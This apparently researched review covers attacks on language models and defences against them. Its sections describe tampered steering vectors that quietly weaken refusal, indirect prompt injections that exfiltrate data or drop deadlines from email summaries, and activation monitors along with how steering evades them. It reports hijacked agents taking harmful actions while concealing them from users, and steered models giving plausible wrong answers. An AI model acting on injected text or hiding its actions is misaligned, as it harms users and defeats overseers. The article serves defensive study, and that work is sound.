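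The tampered vectors had attack success rates of 20–55%, 19–51 percentage points higher than clean vectors for the same behaviours. The lower-case vector on Llama had the largest rise, from 4% to 55%. The advertised behaviour changed by at most 11 points.

One combination, the lower-case vector on Gemma, would have failed the user's own check. Even the clean vector produced the advertised behaviour only 14% of the time, so a careful user would probably have discarded either version.

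Two other simple checks, comparing the vectors' lengths and measuring the perplexity of harmless replies, wouldn't have helped much. In seven of the eight combinations, the tampered vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. The perplexity also stayed in the same range.

In these tests the vector acted only while the model read the prompt. The team also applied two of the tampered vectors at every token of the reply, at lower strengths. The attack success rate still rose from 2% to 43% for Spanish on Gemma and from 6% to 40% for lower case on Llama. On Llama, the tampered vector produced lower-case replies 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the clean one, so a user comparing the two would have preferred the tampered vector.

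### Auditing the texts

An obvious defence is to have a strong language model read the dataset. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag any text that looked harmful, unethical, similar to a jailbreak or tampered with. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control group, none of 128 harmless prompts and none of the 320 original texts. Of the 960 texts in the tampered datasets, it flagged 17.

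Most of those flags were due to luck. Eleven came from versions of one text about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which a changed word happened to suggest a danger to a child. The other altered texts mostly read like ordinary paraphrases. The harm came from a shift in the average activation of the whole set, which an auditor can't see by reading the texts one by one.

The rate of 17 in 960 understates how useful an auditor could be, because a user needs only one flag to reject a dataset. The 17 flags were spread across 24 tampered datasets, so up to 17 of those datasets could have had at least one flag. But an attacker can run the same auditor before publishing and replace whatever it flags.

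Content screens have the same weakness with fine-tuning data. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two screens each flagged more than 75% of the examples in openly harmful datasets. They flagged at most 2.25% of any dataset of false facts, although training on such data can make a model misaligned. One of the screens, Llama Guard, also flagged 48.8% of a dataset of prudent financial advice, apparently because of its topic.

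The alternative is to examine how the data affects the model's activations, as *DataShield* (2026) does for fine-tuning data. *DataShield* uses harmful prompts, each with one response that complies and one that refuses, to compute a compliance direction in the same way as a contrastive steering vector. It then scores each training example by its shift along this direction and filters out examples that could weaken refusal. The check can be simpler for a steering dataset, because the user can compare the finished vector with the refusal direction.

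### Removing the refusal component

If the harm lies along the refusal direction, a user can subtract that part of the vector. Let $\hat{r}$ be the refusal direction scaled to length one. We want to subtract some multiple $c$ of $\hat{r}$ from $v$ so that the result has no component along $\hat{r}$:

$$(v - c\,\hat{r}) \cdot \hat{r} = v \cdot \hat{r} - c = 0$$

The second step uses $\hat{r} \cdot \hat{r} = 1$. So $c = v \cdot \hat{r}$, and the repaired vector is

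$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For $v = (2, 3)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the dot product is 2 and the repaired vector is $(2, 3) - 2 \times (1, 0) = (0, 3)$. This is the vector the honest texts would have given. Reversing the sign of $\hat{r}$ gives the same answer, so $\hat{r}$ can point either towards refusal or away from it. To estimate $\hat{r}$, the user needs access to the model's activations and a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

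The repair removes little of the vector. If the cosine similarity between $v$ and $\hat{r}$ has magnitude $s$, the repaired vector keeps $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$ of its original length. The tampered vectors had average similarities of 0.22–0.59 with the direction that suppresses refusal, so the repair left them with about 81–98% of their length.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured the repair by the share of the added harm that it removed:

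$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{tampered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{tampered}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

On average, the repair removed about 82% of the increase in attack success rate (ASR). For a vector that had raised the rate from 5% to 55%, this would leave it at 14%, still nearly three times the clean rate. In three of the eight combinations, the repair brought the rate down to the clean level or below. The advertised behaviour changed by no more than 9 points.

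On seven of the eight clean vectors, the repair changed the attack success rate by at most 5 points and the advertised behaviour by at most 2. A user could therefore apply it to any similar download without first checking for tampering. The repair might remove something useful from other vectors. Li and colleagues found that steering towards coordination with other AIs made models harder to jailbreak and that the vector used for this pointed towards refusal, so the repair would remove part of that protection.

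### Rejecting vectors above a similarity threshold

Instead of repairing suspicious vectors, a sharing site could reject any upload whose cosine similarity with the direction that suppresses refusal exceeds a threshold. In this study, the clean vectors had similarities of at most 0.10 in magnitude and the tampered ones averaged at least 0.22, so a threshold between those values would have separated the two groups fairly well.

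An attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay under it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this adaptive attack with the lower-case vector on Llama, the combination where tampering had worked best. With similarity capped at 0.10, the attack success rate was 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% without a cap. The attacker kept about 3% of the original rise in success rate, and never more than 9% at caps from 0.05 to 0.30.

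This is strong evidence for a threshold of 0.10 on that model and behaviour, but it would be a mistake to treat 0.30 as safe. The attacker's search reached a similarity of only 0.21 under the 0.30 cap, so a better search might have done more damage. In another combination of model and behaviour, tampered vectors with an average similarity of 0.22 raised the attack success rate by at least 19 points, and a threshold of 0.30 would have let most of them through.

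Similarity thresholds also flag vectors that nobody has tampered with. Li and colleagues found that ordinary vectors for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) point away from refusal and generally make models easier to jailbreak. A site might reasonably reject such vectors as unsafe, but a high similarity doesn't prove tampering.

### When refusal has more than one direction

Removing the refusal direction works much less well on ordinary vectors that weaken refusal by accident. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) compares this repair with the paper's own method, CAST, on three ordinary vectors. The table gives attack success rates averaged over those vectors and seven kinds of attack.

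| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction recovered only 13%, 45% and 15% of the rise, measured in the same way as the 82% above but against the unsteered model. The results probably differ because Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attacker targeted the same direction that the defender later removed, while accidental damage can lie along other directions. Suppose refusal in the toy model also depends on a second direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The repaired vector $(0, 3)$ has no component along $(1, 0)$, but its dot product with the second direction is still 2.4.

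Real models seem to have several such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 categories and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6 between them, with several pairs nearly perpendicular. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found, in all the models it tested, cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five-dimensional subspaces failed to capture refusal in general contexts, which cover more than harmful requests.

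CAST looks for the unit vector $u$ whose removal from the steering vector best restores refusal, within two limits:

$$\min_u \; L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le \varepsilon_f$$

The safety loss compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful prompts, over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's reply. At each token it computes

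$$D_R = \sum_{s \in R} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the unsteered and steered models' token probabilities, and $R$ is a small set of tokens common in refusals, such as "cannot". If steering with the repaired vector lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, that token contributes $0.8 \ln 2 \approx 0.55$. If steering raises the probability to 0.9, the token contributes about −0.09. The search can therefore make a model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before steering, which happened with both Qwen models.

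The limits stop CAST from solving the problem by making the model refuse everything. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how far the repaired vector's output probabilities differ from the original vector's on prompts that call for the advertised behaviour. $L_{\text{false}}$ measures any increase in refusal on harmless prompts. CAST adds both to the quantity it minimises, with adjustable weights:

$$L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda_e(L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e) + \lambda_f(L_{\text{false}} - \varepsilon_f)$$

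After each step, a weight rises if its limit has been exceeded and falls towards zero if it hasn't:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(L - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits in a test on the Llama model, false refusals rose by 50 points and the steering effect disappeared.

With the limits in place, average attack success was usually lower than the unsteered model's and never more than 5 points above it, at any strength or for any kind of attack, including three kinds that CAST hadn't trained on. The drawbacks were modest. False refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector, and Qwen2.5-14B lost about 12% of the steering effect. Removing a second direction wasn't clearly better, since on Qwen2.5-7B it lowered attack success by another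 2 points but cut the steering effect by more than half.

Li and Kasneci tested CAST on ordinary vectors, so its performance on deliberately tampered ones is unknown. CAST also needs harmful prompts for training, and it protects only refusal.

### Averages that resist bad examples

Another defence is for the user to give extreme examples less weight when computing the vector. An ordinary average weights every example equally, so a few extreme ones can shift it a lot. For example, the average of 2, 3, 4 and 31 is 10, but giving 31 a weight of 0.1 and the other numbers a weight of 1 lowers the average to 3.9.

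In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with the Lee–Valiant estimator. It uses the ordinary average to find the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. The user does this separately for the texts with and without the behaviour, then subtracts one average from the other as usual.

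Steering mostly still worked when up to 10–20% of the examples were corrupted, even without this protection. Beyond that, swapped labels weakened the intended behaviour, and examples of a different behaviour could add that behaviour to the vector. The Lee–Valiant estimator removed most of the effect of swapped labels, except when 40% of the examples were mislabelled, but several other robust averages barely helped.

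The estimator was less reliable when the added behaviour resembled the intended one. In a test that mixed power-seeking examples into a wealth-seeking dataset, it treated genuine examples as outliers and moved the vector further towards power-seeking. It would probably also do little against Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack, which slightly changed most of the texts and so left no obvious minority to discount.

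General ability tests are also a poor way to detect corrupted steering vectors. Anderson and colleagues found that these vectors had little effect on scores in a short version of MMLU.

### What to test before using a shared vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters and only one target, the refusal direction. Their results may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering. Yang, Meier and colleagues found in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) that refusal in such models also depends on the written reasoning.

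An attacker's goal may also be unrelated to refusal. Yan and colleagues built a steering plug-in that improved refusal as advertised while promoting a chosen brand. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of answers to neutral consumer questions that mentioned Coca-Cola from 27% to 98%. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 84% to 98%, so the plug-in would have looked like an improvement in a safety test.

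Vetting should start with the file format. Four of the eight steering tools that Yan and colleagues audited can run code from a file when they load it, and seven give plug-ins access to other files on the computer. A vector stored as plain numbers is easier to test because the software adds the same vector whatever the user asks.

The user should then test the vector on the model they plan to deploy, at the same strength and token positions. They should include harmful requests, both direct and with jailbreak text, and compare the results with those from the unsteered model. Even a small test would catch tampering as strong as in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' study, but weaker tampering needs a larger test. If a vector makes a model answer 20% of harmful requests, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in 20 requests is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%.

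The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a vector or its repair can make a model refuse them. Goyal and Daumé propose checking related behaviours and resistance to adversarial prompts as well as the intended effect. *SteeringControl* (2025) provides shared code for comparing a steering method's effectiveness with its impact on other behaviours. A user who repairs the vector should rerun all the tests on the repaired version.

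The hardest effects to find are those confined to a subject that nobody thought to test. Comparing steered and unsteered answers to real users' questions, including requests for recommendations, improves the chance of finding them, but no list of questions can cover everything. For simple behaviours, it may be easier for users to write their own dataset, since those in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' study had only 40 texts each. Users then don't have to trust a stranger's wording, although they still need to test the vector for accidental harm.

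## Prompt injection and its concealment from the user

A tampered steering vector takes effect only when someone loads it on a server. An outsider who can only send text has the simpler option of emailing an inbox that an assistant manages, because the assistant reads whatever arrives.

### One assistant, two kinds of injection

Suppose a company runs an assistant whose system prompt limits it to helping with email. A user asks it to summarize the morning's messages, and a tool returns five. One is a cycling club's newsletter that ends with an instruction for any AI assistant to finish its summary with a poem about bicycles. If the assistant includes the poem, the newsletter's author has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The author had no authority to add to the user's request.

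In a direct injection, the instruction comes from the person using the assistant. The same user might say that the company has dropped its email-only rule and then ask for a poem, but users don't have the authority to cancel the company's rule.

Whether an assistant should follow an instruction in an email depends on who has authority over the assistant, not on how the instruction is worded. If a colleague emails the user asking to move a meeting, the assistant should only report the request, because the colleague addressed it to the user. If the user has asked the assistant to do whatever the colleague wants, the assistant should move the meeting. A model therefore can't solve the problem by ignoring every instruction it finds in an email.

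Concealment from the user matters mainly for indirect injection, because someone who types a direct injection knows about it. A user who asks a model to summarise a newsletter containing an injection may never open the newsletter.

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, according to VentureBeat. Dziemian and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with distinguishing direct from indirect injection. Early attacks targeted chatbots, while later ones targeted agents, which can do more damage because they can act as well as write.

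### A nudge and an instruction

The words injected in Gong and colleagues' experiment contained no instruction and only made certain next words slightly more likely. An injected instruction also works by changing token probabilities, but it can change the probabilities of a whole sequence of tokens together.

Suppose an attacker needs an agent to produce one particular command that is 30 tokens long. The probability of the command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

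$$P(x_1, \dots, x_{30}) = \prod_{t=1}^{30} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If a nudge raised every one of these probabilities to 50%, the command would appear about once in a billion attempts. If the model treated the command as its task and gave each token a probability of 99%, the command would appear 74% of the time. A nudge can shift a choice between two cities, but an attacker who wants an agent to send a file needs something closer to an instruction.

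An instruction also works in situations its author never saw. The one in the newsletter's last line could add a poem to the summary whatever the other four emails contain. The instruction is easier to spot than a nudge, though, because anyone who reads the newsletter to the end can see what it is meant to do.

### How a model works out who is speaking

When an agent receives the newsletter in a tool message, the text is labelled as tool output. Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist the instruction inside. It could use the text's status as tool output to treat it as information, whatever the wording, which would work even against new attacks. Or it could recognise wording similar to attacks it met in training, which would work only against familiar ones.

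To find out whether models rely on the role label or the style of the text, the team needed to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. A probe trained on ordinary conversations wouldn't work, because user messages both carry a user label and sound like users, so the probe could learn to recognise either.

The team therefore took passages of ordinary web text and put each one under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in each version, so the probe could distinguish the versions only by the label's effect on the activations. The training set had 1,250 passages for each model. A linear probe gives a token with activation $h$ the score $w_r \cdot h + b_r$ for each role $r$. Training sets the weights $w_r$ and offsets $b_r$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a token scores 3 for user, 1 for tool and 0 for each of the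 other three roles, the probe gives it a 78% probability of being user text and an 11% probability of being tool text. Ye and colleagues call the user probability the token's "Userness".

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, generated with gpt-oss-20b. The probes gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85% for the reasoning role with the correct labels, and 83% with every label removed. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the score stayed at 85%, and the reasoning's Userness was 2%.

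In the next test, which was closer to the newsletter example, the team took 200 real conversations and relabelled what the users had typed as tool output. When style and label conflict, models mostly infer the role from the style. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the relabelled text still had a Userness of 76–88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

Position has a similar effect. The later text appears, the lower it scores as a system prompt on the probe, and adding system labels partway through did not change the score. This may explain why long system prompts lose some of their priority over other text.

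In a diagnostic attack, placing text written in the style of a model's own reasoning in user messages and web pages raised the attack success rate from almost zero to about 60% across six models.

### From 2% to 70%

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the probe's reading predicts the success of more ordinary injections. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The team kept the command the same but wrote 212 frames for it that gave different accounts of who had written it.

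In 1,000 attempts, the team measured the Userness of the command, excluding the frame and the rest of the page, and grouped the attempts by this measurement. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, with an almost steady rise between them. The command asked for the same thing in every attempt, so the request can't explain the difference. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% of Userness measurements.

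An injected command can fail even when it sounds like a user. In another of the team's tests, commands written in the style of a user succeeded 0–2% of the time on most models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b, though the user had also warned the agent about malicious commands. Ye and colleagues attribute such low rates to the models having memorised what common attacks look like. If so, a low success rate for familiar attacks is weak evidence about new ones, and role confusion only partly determines whether an injection works.

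### Does the confusion make the attack work?

Ye and colleagues argue that role confusion causes injections to succeed. But a frame that attributes a command to the user might raise the probe's reading and, separately, make the model more likely to comply. The reading would then predict success without contributing to it.

Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), drew this comparison after repeating the experiments on gpt-oss-20b. The main effects had the same sign as in the original experiments, but not always the same size. Mogford then used steering to test the causal claim for text in the reasoning style, pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction while leaving the text unchanged. If the model uses that direction to decide what to trust, this should change how often attacks succeed.

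Across 16 harmful requests, steering changed the probe's reading but had little effect on how often the requests succeeded. Text in the reasoning style and a plain rewording of it both had readings of about 0.93 after steering, but the first succeeded 75% of the time and the second 25%.

Mogford's control showed that the steering was too weak for the previous result to count for or against the causal claim. The control used a second vector, built from the difference between successful and refused attempts, which should have changed the success rate if the method worked at all. Steering the reworded text towards compliance lowered its success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering the styled text towards refusal lowered its rate from 75% to 62%.

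Mogford also replaced the activations of the styled text with those of the reworded text. This cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it as much. Two other results weigh somewhat against the causal claim. About 95% of the difference in activations between styled and reworded text lay outside the directions the role probe reads, and the probe's reading stopped predicting success once Mogford compared only texts of the same style.

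One of the paper's authors replied that the causal claim rests on the 1,000 attempts, in which the command stayed fixed while the frame changed, and never depended on the probe's direction being the one the model uses. When economists can't control a suspected cause directly, they similarly look for an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through it.

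The frame may not meet that last condition. Besides changing the role a model perceives, a frame could make the command stand out from the page or seem more urgent. Ye and colleagues found that Userness predicted success even among frames that named the user as the author, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out these other effects.

Later steering experiments on gpt-oss-20b gave a clearer result for the user role. They used a vector made from the same command's activations under a user frame and a tool frame. Steering towards the user frame raised attack success far more than random vectors did, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. The vector may carry more than role, since it contains everything that changed between the two frames. Even so, the causal claim now has reasonable support for commands that pose as user text in this model. The question is still open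 for text in the reasoning style.

### A competition that scored concealment

None of these experiments tested whether the user would notice. Gray Swan, an AI security company, included that test in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped design or sponsor the competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

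Each scenario specified a harmless task, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing message. The attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

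When an attempt succeeded, the user received an ordinary-looking summary that left out the deadline. The omission harmed the user and also hid the attack, because only a user who already knew about the deadline could notice that it was missing.

Two judges scored the attacks. The tool judge was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as marking a particular email as read. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply hid the injection and the harmful action. Another might be whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion.

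In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both judges. Two scenarios used only the prompt judge, and seven used only the tool judge, so an attack could succeed in those seven without hiding anything. The organisers based the threshold of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on this data. No human users took part in the scoring, so "concealed" means that a language model found too little in the reply to give the attack away.

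Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap reflects both how often the models took the harmful action and how often they concealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 rarely took the harmful action, and only 24% of the cases where it did passed the prompt judge, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among these three models, the ones that were harder to hijack were also more likely to reveal the attack.

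Other model families didn't follow this pattern. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack than the older Nova 1 Premier, but a larger share of its hijacked replies passed the prompt judge (38% compared with 33%). A developer therefore can't assume that training a model to resist injections will also make it tell the user when one succeeds.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science exam was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

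### What the rates can and can't tell us

The participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger, such as marking a particular email as read. Someone sending a malicious email to a stranger would have to guess or find out what the user will ask, which tools the agent has and what else is in the inbox. The organisers also asked for safety filters outside the models to be turned off, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that they can do before answering. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

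This bound has limits. Attackers couldn't adapt to an agent's reply over several turns, which might have raised the rates. The average also mixes experts with beginners, and a few skilled participants produced many of the successes. The 272,000 attempts include practice runs. Participants submitted only about 68,000 attempts for judging, and 13% of those succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts.

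A model can also be vulnerable in many tasks even when few attempts succeed. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results. At least one attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate against every model.

How often agents are hijacked in the real world depends on how much malicious text they meet, as well as on the rate at which attacks succeed. If an agent reads 1,000 messages a day, one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed, the agent would be hijacked about once every 1,000 days. A company running 10,000 such agents would have about ten successful attacks a day. The competition estimated only the success rate, and under conditions that favoured the attacker.

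Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. They worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks had succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Models trained by different companies therefore share the weakness, and an attack that works on a strong model threatens many others.

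In the same rerun, the attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Reasoning may have helped a little, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also had reasoning enabled during the competition and was the easiest model to attack.

### Rates for newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better. Gemini 3 Pro, which Dziemian and colleagues added for the rerun, failed against 16% of the collected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other recent rates come mostly from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with their models.

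| Model | Reported | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
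| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct injection | 0.01% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's results as the share of attacks resisted, so the table shows 100% minus each figure.

These rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Comparisons within a single test are the clearest sign of progress. On Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two other Anthropic models, were 2.6% and 2.8%. In September 2026 Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

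The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 17.8%, this would reach 95% by the fifteenth attempt and nearly 100% by the two hundredth. The measured figure for Opus 4.6 without safeguards was 78.6%, so attempts weren't independent, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Developers who expect persistent attackers therefore can't use this formula to extrapolate from a single-attempt rate and have to test many attempts directly.

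The absence of successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a low but nonzero success rate. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of scenarios like these, and the scenarios were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Indirect injection is still the harder problem for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Sol failed against about one indirect attack in 35 and one direct attack in 10,000, although the two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model, with low failure rates for attacks in the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content.

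### EchoLeak

The best-known case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. Cross cites it as an indirect injection that could take data out of an organisation without any action by the user. The attacker only had to send an email. Copilot could retrieve that email while answering the user's own question, so the victim didn't have to click on anything.

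Researchers at Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before the details became public in June 2025. Microsoft reported no affected customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that a deployed assistant was vulnerable, but not that anyone used the flaw to steal data.

Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on other products. Ye and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which an emailed invitation let the attacker locate the target, take data and turn on a boiler. VentureBeat described a successful injection against Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The injection also worked when the testers switched to Opus 4.5.

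After reviewing Cowork, Willison objected that it was unfair to tell ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. The competition's results support this objection. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action, its reply passed the concealment check about half the time, so a user who read the reply carefully would often have found nothing suspicious in it.

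## Monitors that read a model's activations

An agent's activations may contain evidence of an attack that its reply hides. Whoever runs the model can read these activations as it works, with little extra computation, and compare them with those that ordinary requests produce. A monitor uses such readings to raise an alarm, whereas the role probes in the previous section used them to study models.

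### Setting an alarm

The operator first runs the model on, say, 1,000 ordinary requests and records the activation at one layer and one token, often the last token before the reply. They then choose a direction to watch, such as a known steering vector scaled to length one, and take its dot product with each activation, which gives one number per request.

Suppose that, of 1,000 readings from ordinary requests, the middle 950 lie between −3 and 5. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a new reading falls outside that range. About 5% of ordinary requests will also trigger an alarm, so the false-positive rate is about 5%. A wider range would give fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

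### How large a change a monitor can detect

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) derived a formula for this in *Steering Awareness*, a study of whether models can report their own steering, which the next section covers. They assume that ordinary activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The covariance is a table of how much each activation value varies and how the values vary together. Steering moves the mean to $\mu + \alpha v$ and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged.

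Given an activation $h$, the monitor compares how probable it would be with and without steering. The logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities is

$$\alpha\, v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

Only the first term depends on the activation. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no monitor with the same false-positive rate can catch more steering than one that sets a threshold on

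$$s = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot. If we write $\delta = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$, then $s$ averages 0 without steering and $\alpha\delta$ with it. Its variance is $\delta$ in both cases. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\alpha\delta}{\sqrt{\delta}} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

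If $\Sigma = 4I$, so that each component of the activation varies independently with variance 4, and $v$ has length one, then $v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v = 1/4$ and the SNR is $\alpha/2$. The error rates below assume that steered and unsteered cases are equally likely and that the threshold is halfway between their average scores. A steering strength of 1 gives an SNR of 0.5, and the monitor is wrong about 40% of the time, little better than guessing. A strength of 8 gives an SNR of 4 and an error rate of about 2%.

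How easily a monitor can detect a push depends as much on its direction as on its strength. If ordinary activations have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a push of 4 units has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4 along the first and 4 along the second.

Real activations are only roughly Gaussian, and their mean depends on the prompt. A monitor also has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from a limited sample. The formula therefore indicates what makes steering easier to detect, but an operator still has to measure the error rates.

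### The cost of false alarms

Steering is probably rare, so a threshold halfway between the averages would give far too many false alarms. An operator would normally choose an acceptable false-positive rate first. Under the same Gaussian assumption, this determines how much steering the monitor catches:

| SNR | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 0.5% |
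| 2 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Suppose someone steers 100 out of a million requests, with an SNR of 4. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor catches 99 of them but also flags about 50,000 ordinary requests. At 0.1%, it catches 82 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are still false.

Steering that affects every request is easier to catch, because the operator can average many readings. If the readings are independent, averaging $n$ of them multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by $\sqrt{n}$, so an SNR of 0.5 becomes 4 after 64 requests.

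Researchers often summarise a detector by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms, because the operator still has to find a threshold that works on live traffic.

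### Picture borders that steer a model

The best test of such a monitor against covert steering is in *SteeringFrames*, a November 2026 study of models that accept images. Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) made picture borders that affect a model much as a steering vector does. An attacker needs white-box access to the model to make a border, but needs only an image to deliver it. Across nine models, borders that weakened refusal raised the average StrongREJECT score from 0.05 to 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1.

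These borders are hard to spot. Fifteen volunteers saw pairs of pictures that differed only in whether the border had its steering effect. They picked the steering border as more suspicious 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 43–77%), so they may have been guessing. The effect can also be hard to notice in the reply. Another border lowered two models' accuracy on maths and coding tests by 21–39 percentage points, almost entirely through wrong answers that looked ordinary.

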